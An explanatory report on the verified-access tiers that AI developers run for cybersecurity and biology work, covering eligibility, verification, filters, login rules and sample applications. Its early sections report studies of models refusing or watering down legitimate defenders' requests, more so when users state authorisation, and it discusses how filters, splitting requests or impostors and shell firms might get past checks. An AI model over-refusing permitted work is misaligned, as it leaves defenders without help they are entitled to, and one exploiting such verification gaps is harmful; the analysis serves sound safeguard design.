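# Identity-verified and trusted-access tiers for restricted AI capabilities

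## What trusted-access tiers are and why developers built them

A trusted-access tier is a level of service in which an AI developer offers vetted users capabilities or looser safeguards that other users do not get. These capabilities are mostly in cybersecurity and biology. The best-documented programs are those of two American companies, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Anthropic (maker of the Claude models). An applicant typically shows an identity document or company registration, describes the intended work and accepts extra rules. In return, the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse, or the applicant gets a model that is not available to the public. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity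 rating*.

### The same words from a defender and an attacker

Much of the knowledge in cybersecurity and biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. A security team has to find a software flaw before repairing it, and often has to prove that an intruder could exploit it. An intruder has to do the same two things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a repair or a break-in. In biology, *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for measuring when models refuse biological requests, recommends opening some content to everyone, closing the most dangerous content to almost everyone, and limiting a band in between to verified scientists under institutional oversight.

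A filter that has only the text of a request must treat a defender and an attacker alike, so it either shuts out the defender by blocking the request or helps the attacker by allowing it. Developers have mostly leaned towards blocking. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August 2026 many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

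*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models fail to help defenders. Its 2,390 requests come from a national competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all of them were legitimate. The models refused or watered down 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 43.8% for requests to harden a system (tighten its settings against attack), 34.3% for requests to analyse malware, and zero for questions about system logs, which sound nothing like an attack. The models date from 2024, so these rates are historical.

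The researchers' odder result was that the model refused students more often when they said they had permission. It refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), against 11.6% of the rest. Some of that gap may come from the tasks, since people probably explain themselves more when they ask for something touchy. But when the researchers rewrote refused requests without the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of the fall may be chance, because a model that refuses once sometimes answers on a second attempt. The researchers suspect that models have learnt to associate such claims with jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). A model that believed the claim would be no better, since an attacker can type the same sentence. Proof of authorisation therefore has to come from outside the conversation, and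 a trusted-access tier is one way to supply it.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that filters don't have to guess at intent. Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different opening lines, and all three refused one and carried out the other. The researchers agree that nobody can reliably deduce intent from a request, and propose scoring the content instead: how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. A developer could then refuse requests that are dangerous and rarely needed, and serve those that are common and nearly harmless.

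That reduces the problem but does not remove it. A working demonstration of a security flaw scores high on both danger and defensive use, and no weighting of the text will distinguish an attacker who asks for it from a defender. Linder and colleagues also concede that an attacker can split an operation into small requests that each look innocent.

### What an ordinary user can and cannot get

Baseline safeguards are the layered protections that apply to every ordinary user. First, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers that describes the safeguards as of early 2026, gives stealing credentials as an example of a request the model learns to refuse.

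A classifier is a separate automatic filter that scans requests or answers for signs of danger. It can block them outright or pass the request to a weaker model. In early 2026 OpenAI sent suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest coding model at the time, to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic does something similar. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, a post on his German IT-security blog, Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes how the filter cut off an answer from Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and the less capable Opus 4.8 took over. Citing Anthropic's help pages, he adds that the classifier scans everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger it.

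Monitoring and bans work on a longer timescale. Developers keep records of use, search them for patterns that no single request reveals, and restrict or close accounts. OpenAI's early check applied to whole accounts, and the holder of a flagged account could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted-access program. The company planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

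Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from mid-2026, separates "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use", such as exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic blocks both by default, but verification lifts only the dual-use block.

Anonymous users, meaning those whose identity and purpose the developer has not checked, can still get help with some defensive security tasks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) quotes Anthropic's list, which includes reviewing code, patching known problems, looking for flaws in source code the user owns, and sorting security alerts. To test the limits on attack work, Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 on ten staged multi-step cyber operations, five attempts each, under the safeguards that each group of users would meet. Without approval, the filter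 stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the entry tier for defenders, it stopped 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. At the tier for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, it stopped none, and the model completed 34 and failed the other 16 on its own. The prompts came from a benchmark, so the result does not show how well the filter would work against a user who disguises the request.

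### Three ways to unlock an ability

The lightest method is to loosen the filters around a model already in general use. In Daybreak Blue, the entry tier of OpenAI's security program, approved defenders get GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the system-level filters that screen other people's security requests, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The model's own refusal training stays in place and has a large effect. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting round a login, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% with them off.

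A developer can also train a second, more permissive version of a model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.6 Sol and offers in the higher Daybreak Red tier, answered 95.0% of the same requests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered 57.3%. The test consists of the kind of request that OpenAI trained the Cyber models to accept, so it probably understates how useful Daybreak Blue is to someone who investigates break-ins or reviews code. A more permissive model is also not necessarily better at every task. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol in one benchmark at turning known flaws into working exploits, but scored lower on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports.

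The most restrictive method is to withhold a model from the public and give access only to selected organisations. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos, which it opened through Project Glasswing to a group of organisations that secure the most critical software (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

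An impostor who gets into a tier with loosened filters gains fuller cooperation from a model that is already on public sale, while one who gets into a program for a withheld model gains abilities that the developer sells to nobody else. The programs mix methods, though. GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised model that OpenAI also restricts to selected customers, and in October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its general verification program, whose tiers now adjust the filters on Mythos models too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page that sets out the current rules, prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent in every tier.

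OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives a concrete example of how responses differ between ordinary users and those with Trusted Access. A user asks for a working demonstration of a publicly known software flaw to check that a repair holds. For an ordinary user, the system either flags the chat and points to the verification program, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether the installed version is affected. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model writes the demonstration, adds a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and documents both.

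The user then asks the model to run the demonstration against a live system at a named address. The model with Trusted Access declines and suggests ways to check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking live systems, tries it locally on the deliberately vulnerable server and reports that it broke into that server. OpenAI notes that it trained this model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so the comparison shows a change in which requests the model accepts. OpenAI chose these examples, and they are not measurements. The published request does not establish that the user had permission to test the address, so any assurance of permission has to come from the checks made before the conversation began.

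### What "verified" covers

Those checks serve several separate purposes that the word "verified" does not distinguish. Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is a particular real person. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Authentication checks at every login that the user is the approved account holder. Anthropic's entry tier requires a second login factor besides the password and the replacement of API keys (the codes software uses to log in) at least every seven days. OpenAI has required hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026. A person can pass the identity check honestly and then lend, sell or lose the account, giving whoever uses it next the same approved access.

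Business verification checks whether an organisation is real. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number. A match in a public register proves that the company is registered, but a shell organisation, which has little or no activity and hides the people behind it, can also be registered.

The hardest of the four questions is "Is this task authorised?", because the answer changes with every job. A professional tester with a valid passport, a well-protected account and a respectable employer can still use the model on a system whose owner never agreed to a test. Anthropic asks companies that test their own defences to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. OpenAI relies on restrictions on approved use, monitoring and legal attestations. An attestation is a promise, and how much it assures depends on what happens to people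 who break it. OpenAI treats this as unfinished work, and in its May post it ties wider access to greater certainty about the user, the target and the permission for the job. For biology, *BioTIER* lists "the difficulty of verifying intent, not just identity" as a main obstacle, along with shared credentials and spoofing.

### From structured access to Trusted Access for Cyber

The idea predates the programs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a book chapter written at Oxford, argued that AI developers should have been asking how to let people use a system without handing it over, rather than which models and code to publish. Shevlane compared this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Some of the controls he described are built into the software, as refusals are, and others are procedural, such as vetting users. He also suggested that a developer "could offer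 tiered access for different types of actors".

His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 only through its own servers and at first only to approved users. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others and decided some case by case. He also pointed to laboratories that print DNA to order and have to screen the orders. The scheme depends on the developer keeping the model, because someone with a copy can retrain it to remove the restrictions, and nobody can take the copy back. For the same reason, trusted-access tiers make sense only for models that users reach over a network.

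Shevlane also addressed the criticism that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in whom they admit. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and doubted that releasing the technology freely would spread power evenly. Four years later, developers still make most of these decisions, though Anthropic reviews applicants for its highest tier together with the US government.

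By mid-2025 the idea had spread to cyber defence, where it was called differential access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a "Manage Access" approach, in which a developer gives trusted security companies and vetted researchers capabilities that a blanket restriction would deny them. This takes work, because the developer has to choose the defenders and control what each may use.

OpenAI introduced a trusted-access tier for biology in 2025. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. The program is open only to selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI, which reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers connected with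 weapons and continues monitoring.

Trusted Access for Cyber followed on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its internal scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. The program was open to many more users than selected institutions. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, companies could request access for whole teams, and researchers who needed even more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only program. OpenAI said at the time that its goal was for very few users to need to join.

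## The rules of the cybersecurity programs

OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote the rules of their cybersecurity programs several times during 2026. By early December, OpenAI ran two tiers under the name Daybreak, and Anthropic ran three under the name Cyber Verification Program. Both companies check applicants' identities and the work they do. Anthropic includes its strongest models in every tier and loosens the filters further at each step up, while OpenAI reserves its specialised cyber models, and looser restrictions on its newest general models, for the upper tier.

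### From Project Glasswing to a single program

OpenAI's first program let individuals apply on a web page. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which was limited to a closed list. In April 2026, it let selected companies use its unreleased Mythos model to prepare their defences, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. Other security professionals whose work repeatedly triggered the filters on the Claude Opus and Sonnet models could apply for free to the first version of the Cyber Verification Program, which had one level of access. In July Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days, and offered an appeal form because it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

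Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because the figure comes from a survey of only some partners. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) puts the number of survey reports at 33 and adds that the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. The partners evidently used the model a great deal, but the count does not measure how many of these flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited.

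On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programs. Glasswing members moved into the top tier, and Help Net Security reports that they need no new approval for the models they already use. The larger change is that even the lowest of the three tiers now includes Mythos models. An independent researcher with a personal subscription can therefore apply for models that six months earlier were open only to organisations Anthropic had chosen, though with stricter filters than Glasswing members have.

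Two days later, in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It added a program for defenders of operational technology, the control systems that run power grids, water supplies and transport. Members get frontier models, on-site engineers, and research on the groups that attack these systems.

### The tiers side by side

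The table gives the rules as Anthropic and OpenAI published them at the turn of November and December 2026.

| | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: Red Team Access | Anthropic: Specialized Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Testing firms and in-house or government attack teams | Organisations that test critical systems | Adults, companies, governments | Businesses; no individual applications |
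| Proof required | Photo ID, perhaps a selfie; organisations add registration details; description of the work | The same, plus evidence of a testing record and more security controls | The same controls and more, authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier does not allow | Individuals: ID check, paid plan, hardware key. Organisations: review of their details and planned work | Separate approval, stronger verification |
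| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Fewer refusals on some general models | Fewer refusals on more general models, plus cyber models |
| What stays banned | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any stated malicious intent | The same | The same | Work on systems without permission; sharing or reselling access; serving outside customers | The same |
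| User limit | No default limit; individual access covers one person | 75 | 25 | No published number | No published number |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | The same | The same | Approval leaves existing settings unchanged | The same; extra conditions for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None | None published | None published |
| Grounds for removal | Activity that breaks Anthropic's policies; serving clients without approval | The same | The same | For individuals, loss of the paid plan, account security or hardware key; other policy decisions | No specific list in the help pages |

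Several of these entries are only weeks old. In late October, Anthropic asked for one application and promised an answer within seven business days. Its reviewers chose the highest suitable tier for each applicant. By December, applicants picked a tier themselves, and Defense Access and Red Team Access had separate response-time targets.

### What Anthropic asks at each level

Defense Access covers defensive security work, including investigating incidents, analysing malware, and confirming that reported flaws are real. Red Team Access covers writing exploits and imitating attackers, and Anthropic reserves it for organisations whose core work is offensive security.

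To get Red Team Access, a company with its own attack team has to prove that it runs a serious security program. As proof, Anthropic accepts the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current certificate or report under a common audit standard (ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 Type II), or a bug bounty program that is at least a year old and pays outsiders who find and report flaws. The company also names the team, its leader and its rough size, and shows the team's skill through certificates, published research or a redacted test report. A government team gives the same details about its people but does not have to document a security program.

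Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check in a public registry, a certification directory or the issuer's site. It says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and that the name on the evidence must match the name being verified. This makes forgery harder, because an impostor would need an entry in records kept by a third party.

The security controls are less reliable because they depend mostly on attestation. Applicants for Red Team Access attest to sign-in that a fake login page cannot capture, accounts on the company's own domain, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Anthropic's software can enforce a few of the program's rules directly. In the Console, where businesses manage their use of the models, a workspace (a separate area with its own users and settings) stays inactive until it meets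 the tier's requirements. The published rules do not cover how Anthropic would find out that a firm had skipped its background checks.

The software also enforces the limits of 75 and 25 users. Every administrator takes up a seat, even those who do no testing, so an organisation with 20 administrators in the top tier has five seats left for other people. If an organisation goes over its limit, all its workspaces lose the program's access until the number comes down. The organisation can add new members without applying again, but they must belong to the team named in the application.

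The filters do little to stop ordinary attack work by firms with Red Team Access. In Anthropic's test of staged cyber operations, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded about as often under this tier's safeguards as it did with none, when its success rate was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat. The tier still blocks, in real time, actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security. For everything else, Anthropic relies on vetting users and monitoring what they do.

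Specialized Access removes more of the remaining blocks. Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems such as flight software or interbank transfers, and must describe what they cannot do in the Red Team tier. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic tells most infrastructure operators to choose Defense Access. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, including those from foreign companies such as banks. Anthropic's help pages don't name the agency or give the criteria. In October Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access in the United States and abroad.

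The October version of the rules also gave reasons Anthropic might reject an organisation at any level. The organisation's business might fall outside defence, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers the legal environment, including the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers are more likely to use the capabilities for other purposes. A firm can therefore pass every document check and still be refused because of its location or its customers.

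Participants must let Anthropic keep records of requests and answers so that it can look for misuse after approving them. The exception is organisations that already have a retention exemption for the Mythos models or for Claude Fable, another of Anthropic's advanced model lines. They may use the program with zero data retention for their own internal work. Anthropic has also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible companies would keep the records in cloud storage that they control. In October it expected to offer this in the autumn, but the help page still described it as forthcoming in early December.

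### What OpenAI unlocks in each tier

OpenAI launched Daybreak, a collection of security tools, in June 2026. Trusted Access for Cyber is the part that governs admission. At launch there were three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Blue and Red tiers replaced these in August, and the list of models has grown quickly since. OpenAI gave the following position on 30 November. "Reduced refusals" means looser safeguards, though OpenAI never removes all of them.

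| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
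| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only, until February 2027 in the API |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

A Blue member can therefore use Astra, but outside a Red-approved organisation gets the same treatment as any other customer. The rules change quickly here too. On 21 November OpenAI wrote that only Red customers had reduced refusals on Astra. Nine days later its overview also included Blue users whose organisation held Red approval. The tables also show that approval depends heavily on the product. OpenAI may give Blue members access next month that it withholds this month, without having learnt anything new about them.

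After approval for Daybreak, someone still has to turn on the access. For software that uses OpenAI's models through its API (programming interface), an owner of the organisation must enable the tier for a specific project, which cannot be the default project. In a ChatGPT workspace, an administrator gives the permission to chosen roles. Individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then have to turn on a toggle, which is off by default, before making a request.

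This is narrower than the earlier arrangement. In June OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work and keep customer traffic out of it. With project-level switches, a company can keep one organisation and apply the looser safeguards to a small part of its traffic. OpenAI has also changed the default. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that does not specify Daybreak gets standard safeguards, whereas earlier models gave it the highest tier available. The project-level switches limit accidents and careless sharing inside an approved organisation, but they do little against a dishonest administrator, because administrators control them.

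An organisation with Red approval needs a second approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November. OpenAI accepts API requests for the model only from network addresses on an agreed list, and customers with zero data retention must also set up what OpenAI calls "Private Safety Processing". According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop, the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training addresses errors by the model, such as moving from the permitted target to a neighbouring system, rather than use by someone who had no permission to begin with.

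Everywhere else, Daybreak approval does not change a customer's data retention terms, and a customer that wants zero data retention has to negotiate it separately. Anthropic, by contrast, requires retention unless the organisation has an exemption. OpenAI may therefore have less data to inspect afterwards from a Daybreak customer with zero data retention than Anthropic would have under its default.

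### How the account-security deadline moved

An identity check does little to restrict access if a thief can log in to the account afterward. In 2026 both developers tightened the login rules for approved users, and OpenAI changed its deadlines during the process.

On 7 May OpenAI announced that individuals with access to its most capable and permissive models would have to turn on Advanced Account Security from 1 June. This setting replaces passwords and emailed or texted codes with passkeys or security keys. A passkey is a secret stored on a device. The device proves to the real site that it has the secret without sending the secret to the site, so a fake page cannot copy it. Organisations could take the easier option of attesting that their own company login resisted phishing.

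By July OpenAI had announced a stricter version. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that from 1 September individual members would need a passkey held on a physical device, and those without one would revert to ordinary access. On 10 August OpenAI confirmed the date and applied the rule to every individual account in Daybreak. Its help page of 20 August still listed 1 September, but the November pages give existing members until 1 October. OpenAI evidently postponed the deadline by a month, and its help pages do not explain why.

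The rule also became more specific. A passkey stored on a phone or laptop or in a password manager does not count, because the owner may be able to copy it to another device. The member needs at least one physical key that meets the FIDO2 industry standard and keeps its secret on the device. During registration, the key sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI checks. Two models from one manufacturer currently fail this check.

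Besides stopping phishing, this keeps members from sharing an account by passing on a password, although lending the key or leaving a computer logged in might still work. Honest members can also lock themselves out. Someone who loses the key can use a saved recovery code and then wait 48 hours. Someone who loses every sign-in method and every recovery code may never get the account back, because OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the setting, which also prevents impostors from talking them into it.

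Anthropic set its own deadline for Defense Access at 15 December 2026. Until then, customers can use any second login factor, and API keys can last up to seven days. From that date, Anthropic requires a phishing-resistant second factor and bans long-lived keys. It recommends that a company's software instead prove its identity and receive a temporary credential each time. Anyone who holds an API key can use it, so under the seven-day limit a thief could use a stolen key for up to a week. In the two upper tiers, the Console already requires customers to turn API keys off, although the list of controls that applicants attest to still includes replacing them weekly.

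### A bug bounty hunter applies

Suppose a freelance researcher earns money by reporting flaws to companies with bug bounty programs, and Claude keeps refusing to help confirm a flaw.

The researcher needs a paid Claude plan, opens Anthropic's verification portal and chooses to verify as an individual, which rules out the upper tiers because only organisations can apply for them. The researcher then passes a photo ID check, describes the work and can add a link to a public bug bounty profile. The name on the evidence has to match the person, so a researcher who publishes under a pseudonym may have to connect it with the name on the ID. Anthropic does not allow changes after submission.

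Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. After approval, access turns on automatically on a personal plan. This access covers independent bug bounty research that follows the bounty program's rules. Anthropic treats the same work for a paying client as external use, which needs another approval. Exploit development remains in the Red Team tier, so a researcher may confirm that a flaw is real but can still be blocked when trying to build a full attack with it. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

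OpenAI reverses the order and secures the account before checking identity. The researcher must register at least two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical key, and save the recovery codes. The system then signs the account out on every device. The researcher must sign in again before starting the identity check, which is run by Persona, an outside verification company. According to Biometric Update, it combines a government ID check, customer checks like those banks make, and other signals such as the health of the device. The researcher must be at least 18 and live in a region where OpenAI offers the program. Finally, the researcher chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak.

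Meeting all these requirements does not guarantee approval. In August, OpenAI did not allow a second attempt or an appeal after a failed verification. By November, applicants could try again if the verification page offered the option, but support staff still could not overrule a result or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic's seven-day rule gives rejected applicants a clearer way to try again, but it also gives impostors more attempts.

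An approved researcher gets Daybreak Blue and turns on the toggle in Codex when a task needs it. GPT-6 Sol will then refuse less often. OpenAI can withdraw access if the researcher lets the paid plan lapse, turns off Advanced Account Security or removes the only qualifying key. Restoring the key does not restore the approval, and after a lapse in account security the researcher has to complete the identity check again. OpenAI also asked some Blue members to verify again after an error in its own process in August.

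### A penetration-testing firm applies

A penetration-testing firm breaks into its clients' systems with their permission and reports how it got in. Such a firm needs the upper tiers because the lower ones still block many of its routine requests.

An organisation's administrator submits a single application to Anthropic from a Console or Enterprise account, giving the firm's registration details and the applicant's identity. The firm then chooses which kind of evidence to give. An established firm needs one item in its own name, which can be a listing as an organisation that may assign official numbers to new vulnerabilities, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability, or a recognised testing accreditation.

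A smaller firm with none of these has to meet four conditions. It must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a contract, report or client reference from the past year. The one-year minimum would exclude a company set up last month just to apply, and the staff and client requirements make it harder for a shell organisation to pass. The rules for established firms set no minimum age, presumably because Anthropic treats the outside credential as sufficient. Meeting either set of conditions does not guarantee approval.

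After the firm attests to its security controls, Anthropic aims to complete its review within two weeks, but high demand was making reviews longer in December. In the meantime, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies.

Testing firms could easily miss that approval for Red Team Access covers only their own code, products and infrastructure, not the client systems they are in business to test. To use Claude on a client's network, a firm must register a managed service, explain how the service runs and what clients receive, and have a company officer sign off. Clients may receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they may not send prompts to the model or see its raw output. Each service needs its own approval, which takes about a week, and a firm that starts client work without one can lose its place in the program. Under this rule, Anthropic receives a description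 of the service but not a list of the clients or the systems under test.

OpenAI publishes fewer documents on how it handles the same firm. Any employee can start the application, but an enterprise administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval covers both the API and the workspace for ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security skills, the work it plans and the workspace it will use. The help pages have no equivalent of Anthropic's list of accepted certificates and registers, so a firm cannot judge its chances in advance. OpenAI also states that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

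Daybreak Red requires a separate approval. An approved firm can use GPT-5.6-Cyber once its administrators have enabled Red for the right people and projects. OpenAI allows work on systems that the firm does not own if it has explicit permission to test them, but limits Daybreak to internal use and forbids extending it to customers. These rules seem to let the firm's staff test a client's system with the client's permission but bar the client from accessing the model. OpenAI draws this boundary less precisely than Anthropic does with its category of managed services, so a careful firm would ask OpenAI before its first job.

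### Access through a cloud provider or a security product

Many companies use AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where they already keep their data and pay their bills. In these cases, the model's developer may not see the records it relies on for monitoring.

Anthropic itself decides which applicants to admit. An applicant creates an Anthropic account, links it to its cloud account and runs a command in the cloud account to prove control of that account. An organisation can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google projects. Mythos models become available on a cloud service about five business days after approval. On Google's Agent Platform, customers must accept an additional safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

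In July, Anthropic did not offer the Cyber Verification Program on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers, or on Google's Vertex service. By December it offered it on Vertex, but Bedrock still did not support the human review of automatic filters' alerts that the program requires by default. Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers that have an exemption from data retention, meaning it has already agreed not to keep their records. It plans to add others through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

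Daybreak is also available on Bedrock, where customers still need OpenAI's approval. For Bedrock, OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol in the Blue tier and GPT-5.6-Cyber in the Red tier, both a generation behind the newest models it offers directly.

The people who use a security product are customers of its maker and may never have dealt with the AI developer. Some coding tools that run on Claude can pass their users to Anthropic, which verifies them itself for the Defense or Red Team tier, but not for Specialized Access. For a company that wants to build its own product on the program's models, the rules depend on how much control its customers would have. If customers only receive results and can't direct the model or see its raw output, Anthropic accepts applications at the Defense level, with data retention switched on. In October it was only collecting expressions of interest in these products.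 It still accepts no applications for products in which customers can write their own prompts, because they would be using a model with loosened safeguards without an identity check.

OpenAI does not let companies with ordinary Daybreak approval resell its models or embed them in products. It directs companies with outside customers to a separate partner program, which lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) presented the August tiers as a new option for companies that manage security for others. Such a company would have to keep the ordinary tiers for its own staff and join the partner program before giving customers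 a product that contains the models.

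## The rules of the biology and life-science programs

OpenAI's life-science programs admit companies, research institutes, public agencies and single university laboratories, but not freelance biologists. A freelance security researcher, by contrast, can join a cyber program with a photo ID and a well-secured account. Anthropic blocks most advanced biology by default in its strongest public model and runs a separate verification program for life scientists.

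### OpenAI's three routes

Trusted Access for Biology Research lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's mainline models, the general-purpose models it also sells to other customers, for biological work. The approved uses in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* include vaccine development, genomics, regulatory paperwork, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means examining biotech companies before investing in them. A customer may use the program only for the activities listed in its application.

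OpenAI directs organisations to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research, if they need its most capable biology models. It launched the first one on 16 April 2026 as a research preview for business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific among the early users. With the next version, OpenAI opened the program to eligible organisations worldwide and offered to manage a workspace for those without an Enterprise account. The preview ended on 11 September, and published prices took effect on 5 October.

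OpenAI divides GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. Discovery covers everyday scientific work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research covers what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and a limited set of its members can also use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery approval needs another review to move up. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the help page with the current rules, says that Discovery has stricter monitoring than Research. The tier with the strongest models therefore has lighter monitoring, which would make an impostor who passed the Research review harder to detect. OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-6 Cyber, adding technical controls for the most capable model.

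That review matters more because OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model is built on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI treats trusted access as its primary safeguard. In Daybreak Blue, by contrast, the model's refusal training stays in place after approval.

GPT-Rosalind differs from OpenAI's general model less in ability than in willingness to answer, at least on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the version built on GPT-5.5 scored 27.5% on a medicinal chemistry benchmark, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5 itself, and 21.6% against 20.4% on long analyses of genomic data. The gap was wider (63.2% against 55.8%) on a test of linking changes in real laboratory protocols to their results, which scientists do when an experiment fails. This skill is useful to any laboratory, and is plausibly also the help an inexperienced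 attacker would need most.

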